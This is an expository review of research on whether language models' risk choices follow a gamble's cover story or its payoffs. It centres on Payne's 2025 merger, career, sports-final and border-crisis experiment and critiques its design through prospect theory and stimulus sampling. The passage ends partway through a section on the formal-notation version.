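# Do framing effects in language models follow the story or the payoffs?

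## What is a framing effect, and what would it mean to follow the payoffs?

A framing effect occurs when a change in how the options are described changes a choice, even though the outcomes stay the same. For example, a patient might agree to an operation with a 90% chance of survival but refuse it when the surgeon describes it as having a 10% chance of death. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out because they assume that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same preferences. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) calls this assumption description invariance. People regularly violate it, and so do many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

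Some studies of language models have changed the description of a gamble by changing its subject. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models on the same gamble in several settings, including a business merger, a career move, a sports final and a border dispute. The models took very different risks from one setting to the next. They may have relied on semantic associations, which are links between words and typical behaviour that a model learns from text. Or they may have acted on goals that the settings implied, or handled the numbers in some odd way. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms, most of which come from the study of human choice.

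### One gamble with three options

Payne's gamble pays in points. The outcomes and their probabilities, as stated in numbers, are its payoff structure.

| Option | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points for certain | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5² − 0.25 = 0 |
| 50% chance of 1 point, otherwise nothing | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1² − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 25% chance of 2 points, otherwise nothing | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 2² − 0.25 = 0.75 |

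To get an expected value, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. It is the average payoff over many plays. Variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around that average: it is the average squared distance from the expected value. The quick way to compute it is to average the squared outcomes and subtract the square of the expected value, which is 0.25 for all three options. (Payne's appendix prints 0.375 for the last variance, a slip that leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.)

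A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so is indifferent among the three options. A risk-averse chooser takes the sure 0.5, and a strongly risk-seeking one takes the 25% chance of 2 points. Because the expected values are equal, even a slight preference for or against risk determines the choice. The gamble is therefore good at detecting a risk preference but poor at measuring its strength, since someone who would give up half the expected value for safety picks the same option as someone who would give up a hundredth of it.

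A better measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measure it in language models by offering sure amounts from 5 to 15 game tokens against a fixed gamble, such as a 50% chance of 20 tokens. A model that becomes indifferent at 10 tokens is risk-neutral, while one that becomes indifferent at 7 will give up 3 tokens of expected value for certainty. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992, the median participant valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36.

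Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a chooser may prefer the sure thing either because they dislike variation or because they have little use for a larger amount. With money, one can at least guess how useful a larger amount would be. A "point" has no known use, so a chooser can only work out what 2 points are good for from the story around the gamble.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the first.

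Another 155 students read the same introduction, but with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme. The payoffs were the same in both versions, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The two programmes also have the same expected value, 200 people saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

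They called the introduction that both groups read the "cover story". A cover story is the setting of a decision, such as an epidemic, a merger or a match. Gain-loss wording describes the same outcomes either as things gained or saved, or as things lost. The disease problem changes the wording but not the cover story.

Switching between options that tie doesn't change the average payoff, but in other problems switching can lose money. In the same article, 150 people faced two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the gamble on the loss were chosen together by 73% of people. This pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance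 of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, everyone chose the better one.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, had already proposed an account of such choices. In their theory people value gains and losses, measured from a reference point, rather than the total they end up with. The 1992 version gives the value function this form:

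v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

With an exponent below 1, each additional unit counts for less than the one before. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses and a median λ of 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students.

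Those numbers reproduce the preference reversal in the disease problem. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the sure programme has a value of 200^0.88, or about 105.9, and the gamble has a value of a third of 600^0.88, or about 92.8, so the sure programme is preferred. When they are described as deaths, the sure programme has a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −438.5, and the gamble has a value of two thirds of −2.25 × 600^0.88, or about −417.7, so the gamble is preferred.

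The bend in the curve alone produces this reversal. Loss aversion plays no part, because λ multiplies both of the loss options and cancels out. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on the size of λ, which is in some dispute. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites a pooled analysis of 17 studies of financial lotteries that estimated λ at 1.31.

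The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Adding the 1992 weights barely changes the first comparison in the disease problem and widens the gap in the second. The weights matter more for the three-option gamble. On the value curve alone, its options are worth 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46 as gains, so the sure option is best. But the weights turn a 50% chance into about 0.42 and a 25% chance into about 0.29. The options are then worth roughly 0.543, 0.421 and 0.535, which puts the 25% chance almost level with the sure option. The prediction that people play safe with gains is therefore much weaker for this gamble than the disease problem would suggest.

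A larger gap in the theory is that the formula applies only once the chooser has settled what counts as zero, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that they have no formal theory of that earlier step. In an example from their 1981 article, a bettor has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. Measured from the present moment, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. Measured from the morning, it offers a chance to break even or a loss of $150, and prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in this case. The story of the afternoon can change what the bettor counts as zero, even though the bet is the same. A story about a merger or a military crisis could do this too, without mentioning gains or losses.

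### Changing the wording, the story or the numbers

An experimenter can therefore change the gain-loss wording, the cover story or the numbers, and ideally changes only one at a time. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, began with four problems. The outbreak and reserve fund problems always had gain wording, and the storm and wildfire problems always had loss wording, so any difference between the two pairs could have come from the topic. For the language models, they therefore added a version of each problem with the same topic and facts but the opposite wording.

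Comparing three idealised choosers shows what each change can reveal. The first follows only the payoffs. The second follows only the story and picks whatever suits the setting, such as a bold option in a final or a patient one in a negotiation. The third chooses as prospect theory predicts.

| Change | Follows only the payoffs | Follows only the story | Obeys prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss wording, with story and numbers fixed | Same choice | Same choice, unless the new wording alters the situation in the story | May switch |
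| Cover story, with wording and numbers fixed | Same choice | May switch | Same choice, unless the story moves the reference point |
| Numbers, with wording and story fixed | Switches once another option becomes better | Same choice | Switches once another option becomes better |

A chooser follows the payoffs if its choice can change when the numbers change but not when only the story does. A chooser that takes the sure 0.5 in every setting, and switches only when the gamble becomes generous enough, is consistently risk-averse rather than risk-neutral, but it still follows the payoffs.

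The tie in Payne's gamble complicates the second row of the table. A risk-neutral chooser could let the setting decide among the three options without losing any expected value, so someone whose choice changes with the story may still be paying close attention to the numbers. Changing the sure payment gives a sharper test. A risk-neutral chooser should take it in every story if it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 points, and refuse it in every story if it falls to 0.4. A chooser who still gambles in the final and plays safe in the negotiation is following the story.

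It also helps to know a model's number-only baseline, which is how it chooses when there is no story. Mikaelson and colleagues first gave each model plain gambles over dollars and tokens, then added recipients and realistic settings and measured the shift. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead compares models with an imaginary risk-neutral chooser, called *economicus*, and with the answers of 360 people.

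"Following the story" can mean two different things. Suppose a stranded traveller needs 2 points to buy a ticket home, and only the 25% option can pay that much. The traveller should take it, even though all three options have the same expected value. If the ticket costs 0.5 points, the chances of getting home become 100%, 50% and 25%, and the sure option is best. Buying the ticket is an implied objective, a goal suggested by the story but missing from the stated payoffs. A traveller who responds to it is reasoning about consequences. A model might also pick the 25% option through semantic association, because stranded travellers in stories tend to succeed by taking risks. Changing only the ticket price would separate the two, because only a model pursuing the goal has a reason to switch options.

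### How experimenters question a language model

A language model has no single fixed answer to such a question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Close to 0, the most likely fragment is nearly always chosen, while at 1 each fragment comes up as often as its computed probability implies. Experimenters therefore ask the same question many times and report how often each option comes up. Ge and colleagues asked 10 times per prompt, Payne 25 times for each worded scenario, Chandramouli and Gernand 30 times in fresh conversations, and Mikaelson and colleagues 50 times at each sure amount in their stability tests. If a model's true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten answers and 7 with fifty. More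 repeats estimate one model's response to one prompt more precisely, but they do not replace testing more people or more prompts. All but Payne report a temperature of 1, and some recent models allow no other setting. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default value, and an error message in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows a similar restriction.

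The type of model also matters. A conversational model answers directly, without extended reasoning, though a prompt can ask it to explain itself first. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, which gives it more chance to calculate the three expected values and notice the tie. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the reasoning step in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so all six models they compared answered directly. Mikaelson and colleagues could not switch off reasoning in several of the leading models of 2026, so they ran those models at the provider's default reasoning setting.

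## What happened when one gamble was told as a merger, a career move, a final and a border crisis?

Payne published the experiment in August 2025. It tested five models or model settings: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 4 from Anthropic with and without its "thinking" step. The reasoning models are o3 and Claude 4 with thinking, and the other three are conversational. Payne describes these as the first tests of prospect theory on language models, although Ge and colleagues list earlier ones from 2023 and 2024.

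Each model faced the three-option gamble in six English scenarios. Three were civilian (a merger, a career move and a championship final) and three were geopolitical (a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade dispute). Payne also ran the border dispute in French. Every scenario had a loss version and a gain version, and each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 1,750 answers across all models if none are missing.

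### The scenarios

Every prompt began with a paragraph of context. In the merger, the model is the chief executive of a technology company, and the board is waiting for its recommendation on whether to merge with a competitor. In the final, it is the head coach with two minutes left to play. In the geopolitical scenarios, it leads "State A", and "State B" has occupied some islands, moved into a border region or restricted a trade route. A second paragraph made the situation either threatening or promising.

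| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version | Options, from safest to riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | "currently losing market share to aggressive competitors" | "an opportunity to significantly strengthen its market position" | ACCEPT, COUNTER, DEMAND |
| Career move | "widespread layoffs and reduced opportunities" | "an opportunity to significantly advance your professional standing" | APPLY, NETWORK, STARTUP |
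| Final | "trailing by 15 points with time running out" | "currently tied with 2 minutes remaining" | CONTROL, ATTACK, BLITZ |
| Maritime crisis | "Our territorial sovereignty is under direct threat" | "an opportunity to strengthen our territorial position" | NEGOTIATE, MATCH, ESCALATE |
| Border dispute | "Our sovereign territory is under immediate threat" | "an opportunity to enhance our territorial position" | NEGOTIATE, MATCH, ESCALATE |
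| Trade dispute | "Our economic sovereignty is under severe threat" | "an opportunity to strengthen our economic position" | NEGOTIATE, MATCH, ESCALATE |

The options came last, each with a short description and its odds. A chief executive who accepts the merger terms has a "100% chance of preventing 0.5 points of market share decline" in the loss version and a "100% chance of gaining 0.5 points of market share" in the gain version. Demanding better terms offers a 25% chance of 2 points in both versions. In the maritime crisis, NEGOTIATE means a settlement over half the disputed waters, MATCH means sending "proportional naval forces", and ESCALATE means an operation "with overwhelming force".

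Payne scored the safest option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average score in the gain version. It ranges from −2 to +2, and a positive number means the model took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. With 25 answers to each version, moving one answer up one step changes the effect by 0.04.

### Results

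The effects varied far more between scenarios than between models. The table gives the figures that Payne discusses for each model.

| Model | Civilian scenarios | Geopolitical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Merger −0.20, career −0.37, final +1.84 | Positive in the maritime crisis and border dispute, trade −0.08 |
| o3 | Merger +0.08, career negative, final strongly positive | Positive in the maritime crisis and border dispute, much weaker in trade |
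| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Career −0.52, final +1.40 | Positive in the maritime crisis and border dispute, trade −0.36, French border dispute −0.16 |
| Claude 4 | Merger +0.08, career negative, final strongly positive | Positive throughout; the two Claude settings reach +0.64 at most |
| Claude 4 with thinking | Merger −0.24, career negative, final strongly positive | Positive throughout, close to Claude 4 without thinking |

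The merger story produced hardly any framing effect. If just two answers out of 25 moved one step, the score would be +0.08. Even −0.24 could be chance, because the standard error of the effect is 0.14 when a model's answers split evenly between two neighbouring options.

In the career move, the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. The models applied for the guaranteed job in 87.2% of answers when the story described an industry in decline, but in only 41.6% when it described a chance to advance. From these shares, the pooled effect is between −0.33 and −1.04, depending on how many of the riskier answers were for the startup. Many people would choose the same way, since a guaranteed job is worth more to someone who may soon be out of work.

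The final had by far the largest effects. The models chose BLITZ in 85.6% of answers when the coach's team was 15 points behind, and CONTROL in 88.8% when the team was level. Of the five models, Gemini had the smallest effect and GPT-4o the largest. But being 15 points behind is a different position from being level, so the two versions differed in more than wording.

Framing had moderate effects in the expected direction in the maritime crisis and the border dispute, with almost all of the movement between NEGOTIATE and MATCH. Across the three English geopolitical scenarios, the models chose ESCALATE once in more than 700 valid answers. Payne calls the Claude models "hawkish" because they had the strongest effects, but the word overstates what they did. In an English scenario, an effect of +0.64 would mean that about 16 more answers out of 25 went to a proportional response, rather than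 an attack, when State A was losing.

In the trade dispute, the models negotiated in 88.0% of answers in the loss version and 82.1% in the gain version. They were a little more cautious when losing, so the pooled framing effect is slightly reversed, at about −0.06, although Payne describes it as heavily dampened. Gemini's effect of −0.36 is enough to account for the reversal.

The French translation of the border dispute produced more escalation, with 6.4% of answers escalating in the loss version and 3.3% in the gain version. Payne suspects that French training text presents escalation as a more acceptable policy, but only about a dozen answers escalated, all in response to this one translation.

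Payne found no systematic difference between the reasoning models and the others. In the merger scenario, o3 had the same score as Claude 4 without thinking, while Claude 4 with thinking was closer to GPT-4o. Comparing Claude 4 with and without thinking is the cleanest test available, because the rest of the model stays the same. Turning thinking on changed the geopolitical results little.

### Are the military effects larger?

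The smallest effect in the final, +1.40, is more than twice the largest effect in any geopolitical scenario, +0.64. This contradicts the abstract, where Payne writes that military scenarios produce "far larger 'framing effects' than do civilian settings".

The claim still fails for GPT-4o when its effects are averaged over scenarios. Its three civilian effects average +0.42, even though two are negative. Its three English geopolitical effects average at most +0.40, because one is −0.08 and no model's effect exceeds +0.64 in any of those scenarios.

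Later in the paper, Payne describes nearly the opposite pattern, "semantic dampening", in which the language of statecraft suppresses the extreme risk-taking seen in the final. That description fits the figures. The geopolitical effects were, however, fairly consistent in direction, unlike the civilian ones. All five models took more risk when losing in the maritime crisis and the border dispute, whereas the career move and the final pushed them in opposite directions. The abstract would have been much closer to the results if it had claimed that the geopolitical effects were more consistent, rather than larger.

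### Did the models do the arithmetic?

The models explained each decision before giving it. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o read the explanations and mark which ones calculated expected values. GPT-4o was therefore marking some of its own explanations, but the two models' percentages never differed by more than about 5 points.

| Scenario | Calculated expected value, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to GPT-4o |
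|---|---|---|
| Career move | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Merger | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Final | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| French border dispute | 27.6% | 32.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.6% | 28.0% |
| Trade dispute | 20.4% | 23.2% |

The story clearly affected whether the models calculated. It is less clear whether calculating affected their choices. Payne reports no correlation between calculation and framing in one place, but writes in another that calculation "correlates with an aggregate dampening of the framing effect".

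The scenario averages support the first answer. The models calculated most often in the career move, which had a strong reversed effect, and least often in the trade dispute, which had almost none. The merger is an exception, with frequent calculation and a weak effect, but it is only one of seven scenarios. Comparing scenarios is a poor test, though, because they differ in so much else. A better test would take a single prompt and compare the answers that include the calculation with those that don't.

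Comparing two models also suggests that calculating expected value had little influence on framing effects. o3 calculated it correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios, while GPT-4o rarely did so in any scenario. Yet in the geopolitical scenarios, Payne describes both models as showing moderate framing effects in the confrontations and weak ones in the trade dispute.

Two of o3's answers to the maritime crisis show why. In both, o3 correctly calculated that every option was worth 0.5 points. In one, it wrote that "the differentiator is downside risk vs. strategic signalling" and chose MATCH, partly because a settlement would reward State B and invite further encroachment. In the other, it chose NEGOTIATE, which guaranteed some progress without endangering the alliance or the economy. Both times, o3 broke the tie using consequences that the story implied but the points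 left out.

The arithmetic gave no reason to prefer one option over another in this gamble, so Payne's description of such cases as mathematical understanding "overridden" by the narrative is too strong here.

Explanations of this kind suggest, but do not establish, that the models pursue implied objectives, such as keeping an alliance together or winning a title. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that a model's written reasoning is generated text that may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and recommends treating it as a provisional clue.

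GPT-4o's explanation in the final is one reason for such caution. It rejected CONTROL as "unlikely to alter the outcome" and chose BLITZ as "the only realistic chance to significantly impact the score". But at best, BLITZ stops the opponent from scoring 2 more points, which leaves the team 15 behind. On the stated numbers, someone who cared only about winning the title had no reason to prefer it. GPT-4o may have misread the option while trying to win, or it may have produced the bold play that usually appears in stories about losing teams and then justified it, and its explanation is consistent with both.

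### Payne's interpretation

Payne concludes that the models' rules of thumb for handling risk are contained in language: "Language is the heuristic that does the reasoning." On this view, words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" make a model behave like a "responsible actor" who puts stability first, while a final makes it behave like an aggressive competitor and a career decision like a cautious professional. Payne connects this to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's later idea of "language games", in which the meaning of words depends on the activity they belong to.

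The main argument for this interpretation is that the results varied between scenarios. A model that had only memorised the textbook lesson of prospect theory, that people gamble more when they are losing, would gamble more in every loss version. In the career move, the models gambled less in the loss version. Payne also found that GPT-4o and o3 treated gains and losses alike when formal notation replaced the story.

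This is a good argument against the idea that the model memorised a single rule. It doesn't show that wording alone changes the model's choices, because a model that reasoned about consequences would also behave differently in different stories. Such a model would take the guaranteed job during layoffs because it needs an income, and negotiate at the border because the harm of a war would outweigh the points at stake. A model that imitated the typical behaviour of professionals and statesmen would make the same choices. A test like the change in the stranded traveller's ticket price could have distinguished reasoning from imitation, but Payne's experiment did not include one.

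Because the models almost never chose ESCALATE, Payne calls earlier warnings about language models escalating military simulations "overly simplistic". The result is evidence against the idea that military vocabulary alone makes these models aggressive. But it comes from single decisions in which a settlement was always available and certain to succeed, so it is a weak guide to a crisis with an opponent who responds. Payne went on to study that situation in nuclear crisis games in 2026.

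### One text for each domain

Payne draws conclusions about whole domains, such as sport, careers and national security, but sport, careers and mergers are represented by only one text each. Each text has peculiarities that could have produced its result regardless of the domain.

The coach in the final is 15 points down with two minutes left, which is a desperate position. A coach protecting a narrow lead in the league, or deciding whether to rest an injured player, might have played safe in both versions. In the border dispute's context paragraph, allied nations "expect a measured but firm response", which is close to a description of MATCH. In the maritime crisis, the international community "expects decisive action" instead. A model influenced by one of these sentences would be responding to the story, but its choice would not show how it treats border disputes or maritime crises in general.

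The problem can be written as a sum:

observed effect = effect of the domain + effect of this particular text + sampling noise

Asking the same question more times reduces only the last term. With one text, we can't tell how much of the rest comes from the domain and how much from the text.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl discuss experiments in which researchers compare, for example, one male speaker with one female speaker and then draw conclusions about gender. They argue that the functional sample size of such an experiment is one, however many people take part. The flaw would be obvious if someone compared the names Fred and Mirajoul to study the effect of the number of syllables in names, but it is harder to see when the category feels natural, as gender does, or when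 the example seems typical of its category.

Their best illustration comes from research on child witnesses. Some studies had found that jurors considered children less credible than adults, others found no difference, and others found children more credible. Most of these studies had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues therefore filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each one. Individuals within an age group differed far more than the age groups did. A randomly picked eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly picked adult, so the earlier studies had mostly been comparing one particular child with one particular adult.

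One of Payne's civilian scenarios had almost no framing effect, another had a reversed effect, and a third came close to the maximum. The effect therefore varies more among civilian scenarios than any plausible difference between civilian and military decisions. Nobody knows whether it varies as much within sport or within careers.

The geopolitical group is better covered, with three English texts, but they are not very independent of one another. The maritime crisis and the border dispute share most of their structure and many phrases, including the detail that State B is testing State A's resolve. The trade dispute differs most from these two texts, and it also had a different result. Payne explains this by calling it the "least military" of the set and comparing it to the merger. That may be right, but Payne did not test the explanation on a second trade dispute.

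More laboratories would not help either. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), Monin and Oppenheimer commented on a project in which 36 laboratories repeated an experiment the two had designed. People imagined walking in on a man rolling three dice, and guessed that he had been rolling for longer if they saw three sixes than if they saw two sixes and a three. The effect was significant in 30 of 36 attempts, but every laboratory used the same dice and the same story. Monin and Oppenheimer put more trust in their earlier study, which tested 16 different situations in a single laboratory. The effect was strong in some situations and absent in others, but appeared overall.

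Language models make the mistake more tempting because they can easily produce many answers. Lin points out that repeated answers from one model are not independent observations, as answers from separate people are. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it makes results look more certain than they are. A significance test on GPT-4o's answers about the merger therefore applies only to that prompt, not to mergers in general. The five model settings are also a small sample of models, especially since two are versions of Claude 4, so Lin advises treating differences as descriptions of the models tested.

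Models also infer a lot from small details. In an example Lin takes from earlier research, a model given a product price of $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices and the wider economy have changed too. A phrase such as "time running out" or "widespread layoffs" could prompt many such inferences, and a text on the same subject with different wording could prompt others.

This does not affect every comparison equally. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments in which the same example appears in every condition and something else varies. Payne's comparison of loss and gain versions within a scenario comes close to that, since the setting and the three options stay the same, although the surrounding paragraph changes a good deal. We can therefore safely conclude that these models treated the two versions of this final very differently, but the comparison does not support a claim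 about sport in general.

Similar designs are still in use, sometimes with clearer warnings about their limits. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested classic psychological effects on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one condition, the framing effect was 62 percentage points in a well-known scenario and 79 points in an invented, non-medical one. There were enough answers that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But each domain had only one fixed scenario, so the paper calls the difference only "suggestive" of a domain effect.

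The remedy is to write many texts for each domain and check whether the effect holds across them. Monin and Oppenheimer consider four too few to estimate how much an effect varies from text to text, and mention 30 as an example of a large set. Testing that many is a serious expense with human participants but not with a language model. Thirty sports stories, each with a loss and a gain version and 25 answers to each version, would take 1,500 answers from one model, fewer than Payne collected.

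## Were the decision problems really the same?

Payne writes that the loss and gain versions of each scenario have an "identical mathematical structure", so any difference between them should come from the framing. The stated points match, but someone in the story wants points for what they bring, and in several scenarios half a point brings something different in each version.

### What half a point is worth in a final

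In the prompt for the final, the coach's decision "will determine whether your team wins or loses the title". This implies that the objective is to win, and that points matter only as a means to that. Suppose the chosen play settles the final score. If the teams are level, any lead is enough, so the chances of winning are 100% with CONTROL, 50% with ATTACK and 25% with BLITZ. If the team needs 2 points to win, only BLITZ can provide them, so the chances are 0%, 0% and 25%.

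The general rule is:

chance of winning = probability of gaining at least as many points as the team needs

| Points needed to win | CONTROL | ATTACK | BLITZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 (for example, when level) | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| More than 0.5, up to 1 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| More than 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every option has an expected value of 0.5 points in every row, yet each of them is the best choice in one row. A coach who only wants to win picks CONTROL when the teams are level and BLITZ when the team needs 2 points. On Payne's scale, that is a framing effect of +2, the largest possible and a little more than GPT-4o's +1.84. Switching from safe to risky is correct play here, so it can't count as evidence of bias. (If a level score leads to overtime with even chances, the first row becomes 100%, 75% and 62.5%, and CONTROL is still best.)

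Analysts of real sports reach the same conclusion. According to *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011), a team that will probably lose should make its results more variable, even if that lowers its expected score. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) likewise recommends that likely winners prefer two-point shots and likely losers prefer three-point shots. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of ice hockey teams that take off their goalkeeper when they are behind late in the game, which may give up expected points for a better chance of winning. The coach in the table doesn't have to give up expected points, because every play has the same expected points.

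### Fifteen points behind

Payne's losing team trails by 15 points, so it is worse off than a team that needs 2. Its options only limit further losses, so no play can win the title on the stated numbers. But the story implies that the team can still win, since defeat is inevitable only "without an effective response" and BLITZ is an "all-out aggressive offensive". A model's choice may therefore depend on whether it follows the story or the numbers.

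If a model takes the story literally, it may treat the numbers as a rough guide to how bold each play is, and it should choose the boldest when it is 15 points behind with two minutes left. If it takes the numbers literally, the title is lost whatever it chooses, so BLITZ is no worse than any other play. When the teams are level, both readings favour CONTROL. A model trying only to win the title could therefore have any framing effect from 0 to +2 without making a mistake, and the effects of all five models fall within that range.

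The models didn't necessarily reason well. A careful reader would have pointed out that the story and its numbers disagree, but GPT-4o's argument for BLITZ didn't mention it. Still, missing that conflict is a different fault from taking more risk whenever an outcome is called a loss.

A cleaner test would describe a single position in two ways. Suppose a team leads by 2 points and has to choose how to play the last two minutes.

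| Option | Described as points kept | Described as points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Keep 0.5 points of the lead | Lose 1.5 points of the lead |
| Middle | 50% chance of keeping 1 point, otherwise keep none | 50% chance of losing 1 point, otherwise lose both |
| Risky | 25% chance of keeping both points, otherwise keep none | 25% chance of losing nothing, otherwise lose both |

The final scores and the chances of winning are the same in both columns. A coach who switched from the safe option to the risky one because of the second description would show a framing effect in the strict sense.

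### Losses without a total

Readers can translate "200 saved" into "400 die" because they know that 600 people are at risk. Payne's merger and career stories give no such total. Accepting the merger prevents "0.5 points of market share decline", but the prompt leaves out how large the decline would otherwise be.

Predictions from prospect theory depend on that number. If the company stands to lose 2 points, accepting leaves a loss of 1.5 points. Countering leaves a loss of 1 or 2 points with equal probability, and demanding better terms leaves a 25% chance of no loss and a 75% chance of losing 2. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, and before multiplying by λ, these losses weigh 1.43, 1.42 and 1.38, so the riskiest option is slightly the least bad. But if a chooser takes the threatened decline as the starting point, every prevented point counts as a gain, and the same value curve makes the safest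 option best. The same prompt can therefore lead to opposite predictions. If the company stands to lose only 1 point, it also can't prevent a decline of 2.

The geopolitical options have a simpler problem: both versions describe the payoff as something acquired. In the maritime crisis, NEGOTIATE has a 100% chance of "securing 0.5 points of territorial control" in the loss version and of "gaining" them in the gain version. The border and trade disputes follow the same pattern. The models did negotiate less when State A was under threat (in the maritime crisis, 24.2% of answers against 54.6%), but the payoffs themselves had no loss wording that could have caused this.

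The surrounding text did change. In the loss version of the maritime crisis, State B controls zones that "belong to State A", while in the gain version the zones are "disputed". In a settlement over half the waters, State A therefore gives up part of its own territory in the loss version and gains contested territory in the gain version. Governments treat these as different decisions, and a model that does the same is responding to a difference in the situation.

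The points also aren't proportional to the territory gained. In the border dispute, a settlement for half the region is worth 0.5 points, while taking "the entire disputed region" by force is worth 2. If territory counts in proportion to its area, the whole region should be worth 1 point. MATCH then gives a 50% chance of getting all of it, and ESCALATE only a 25% chance. A model that chooses by area rather than points should never escalate, even if it gives no weight to harm to people. The points could still be right if holding the whole region has strategic value beyond its area, but the prompt mentions none.

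Then there is the human cost. One of o3's explanations lists "probable casualties, economic shock, and the risk of widening conflict" among the drawbacks of ESCALATE, and none of these appears in the points. If c is the cost of such consequences in points, the value of escalation is:

0.5 − c

Because the options tie, even a c of a thousandth of a point makes a peaceful settlement better than ESCALATE. The near absence of escalation in English is what we would expect from any chooser that gives some weight to lives. Payne's "responsible actor" rule of thumb would also explain this result, but isn't needed to explain it. Peaceful settlements can also have hidden drawbacks, such as the risk of further encroachment, which o3 cited.

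### The payoffs never changed

The seven scenarios each have two versions, making 14 prompts, and every option in these prompts is worth 0.5 points on average. Because no option has a higher average payoff than any other, the experiment can't show whether the models respond to payoffs.

Payne introduces the models' explanations with the phrase "words matter, not maths". The experiment supports the claim that words matter, but it provides no evidence that maths doesn't, because the arithmetic never favoured any option. A model that would have switched from BLITZ to CONTROL as soon as CONTROL was worth 0.6 points would have given the same answers as a model that ignored the numbers.

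The tie in expected value also makes it harder to call a framing effect irrational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that most demonstrations of framing assume that exactly one option is best. Here neither option is better for a risk-neutral chooser, so a framing effect doesn't show that either choice was wrong.

They also distinguish indifference from having no settled preference. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer whichever one improves by a penny. But someone who values a hat at "somewhere between $10 and $20" may have no clear preference between the hat and $14, and adding a penny to the money won't create one. A national leader who can't say how many points of territory a casualty is worth may be in this position. Raising the value of NEGOTIATE from 0.5 to 0.6 points might therefore not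 change the choice, even if the leader cares about territory. An experimenter should raise it in several steps, to amounts large enough that the preference ought to be clear.

Changing expected values is still not enough when the story implies a goal. Suppose the team needs 2 points and CONTROL now gives 1.9 for certain. Its expected value is almost four times that of BLITZ, but it can't win the game, while BLITZ wins a quarter of the time. An experimenter who scored answers by expected value alone would count choosing BLITZ as a bias, even though it is the right play. The experiment also has to change the number of points needed, which is like the price of the stranded traveller's ticket, and see whether the model switches to CONTROL when 0.5 points are enough.

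### The same gamble in symbols

To see what happens without a story, Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the gamble in formal notation. The prompt gave a current state, s₀, which was below 0 in the loss version (−3 in one example) and exactly 0 in the gain version. It then defined the problem as follows, with ω standing for the state after the decision:

Δ = ω − s₀

V(Δ) = Δ

A₁: Δ = +0.5 with probability 1

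A₂: Δ = 0 or +1, each with probability 0.5

A₃: Δ = 0 with probability 0.75, or +2 with probability 0.25

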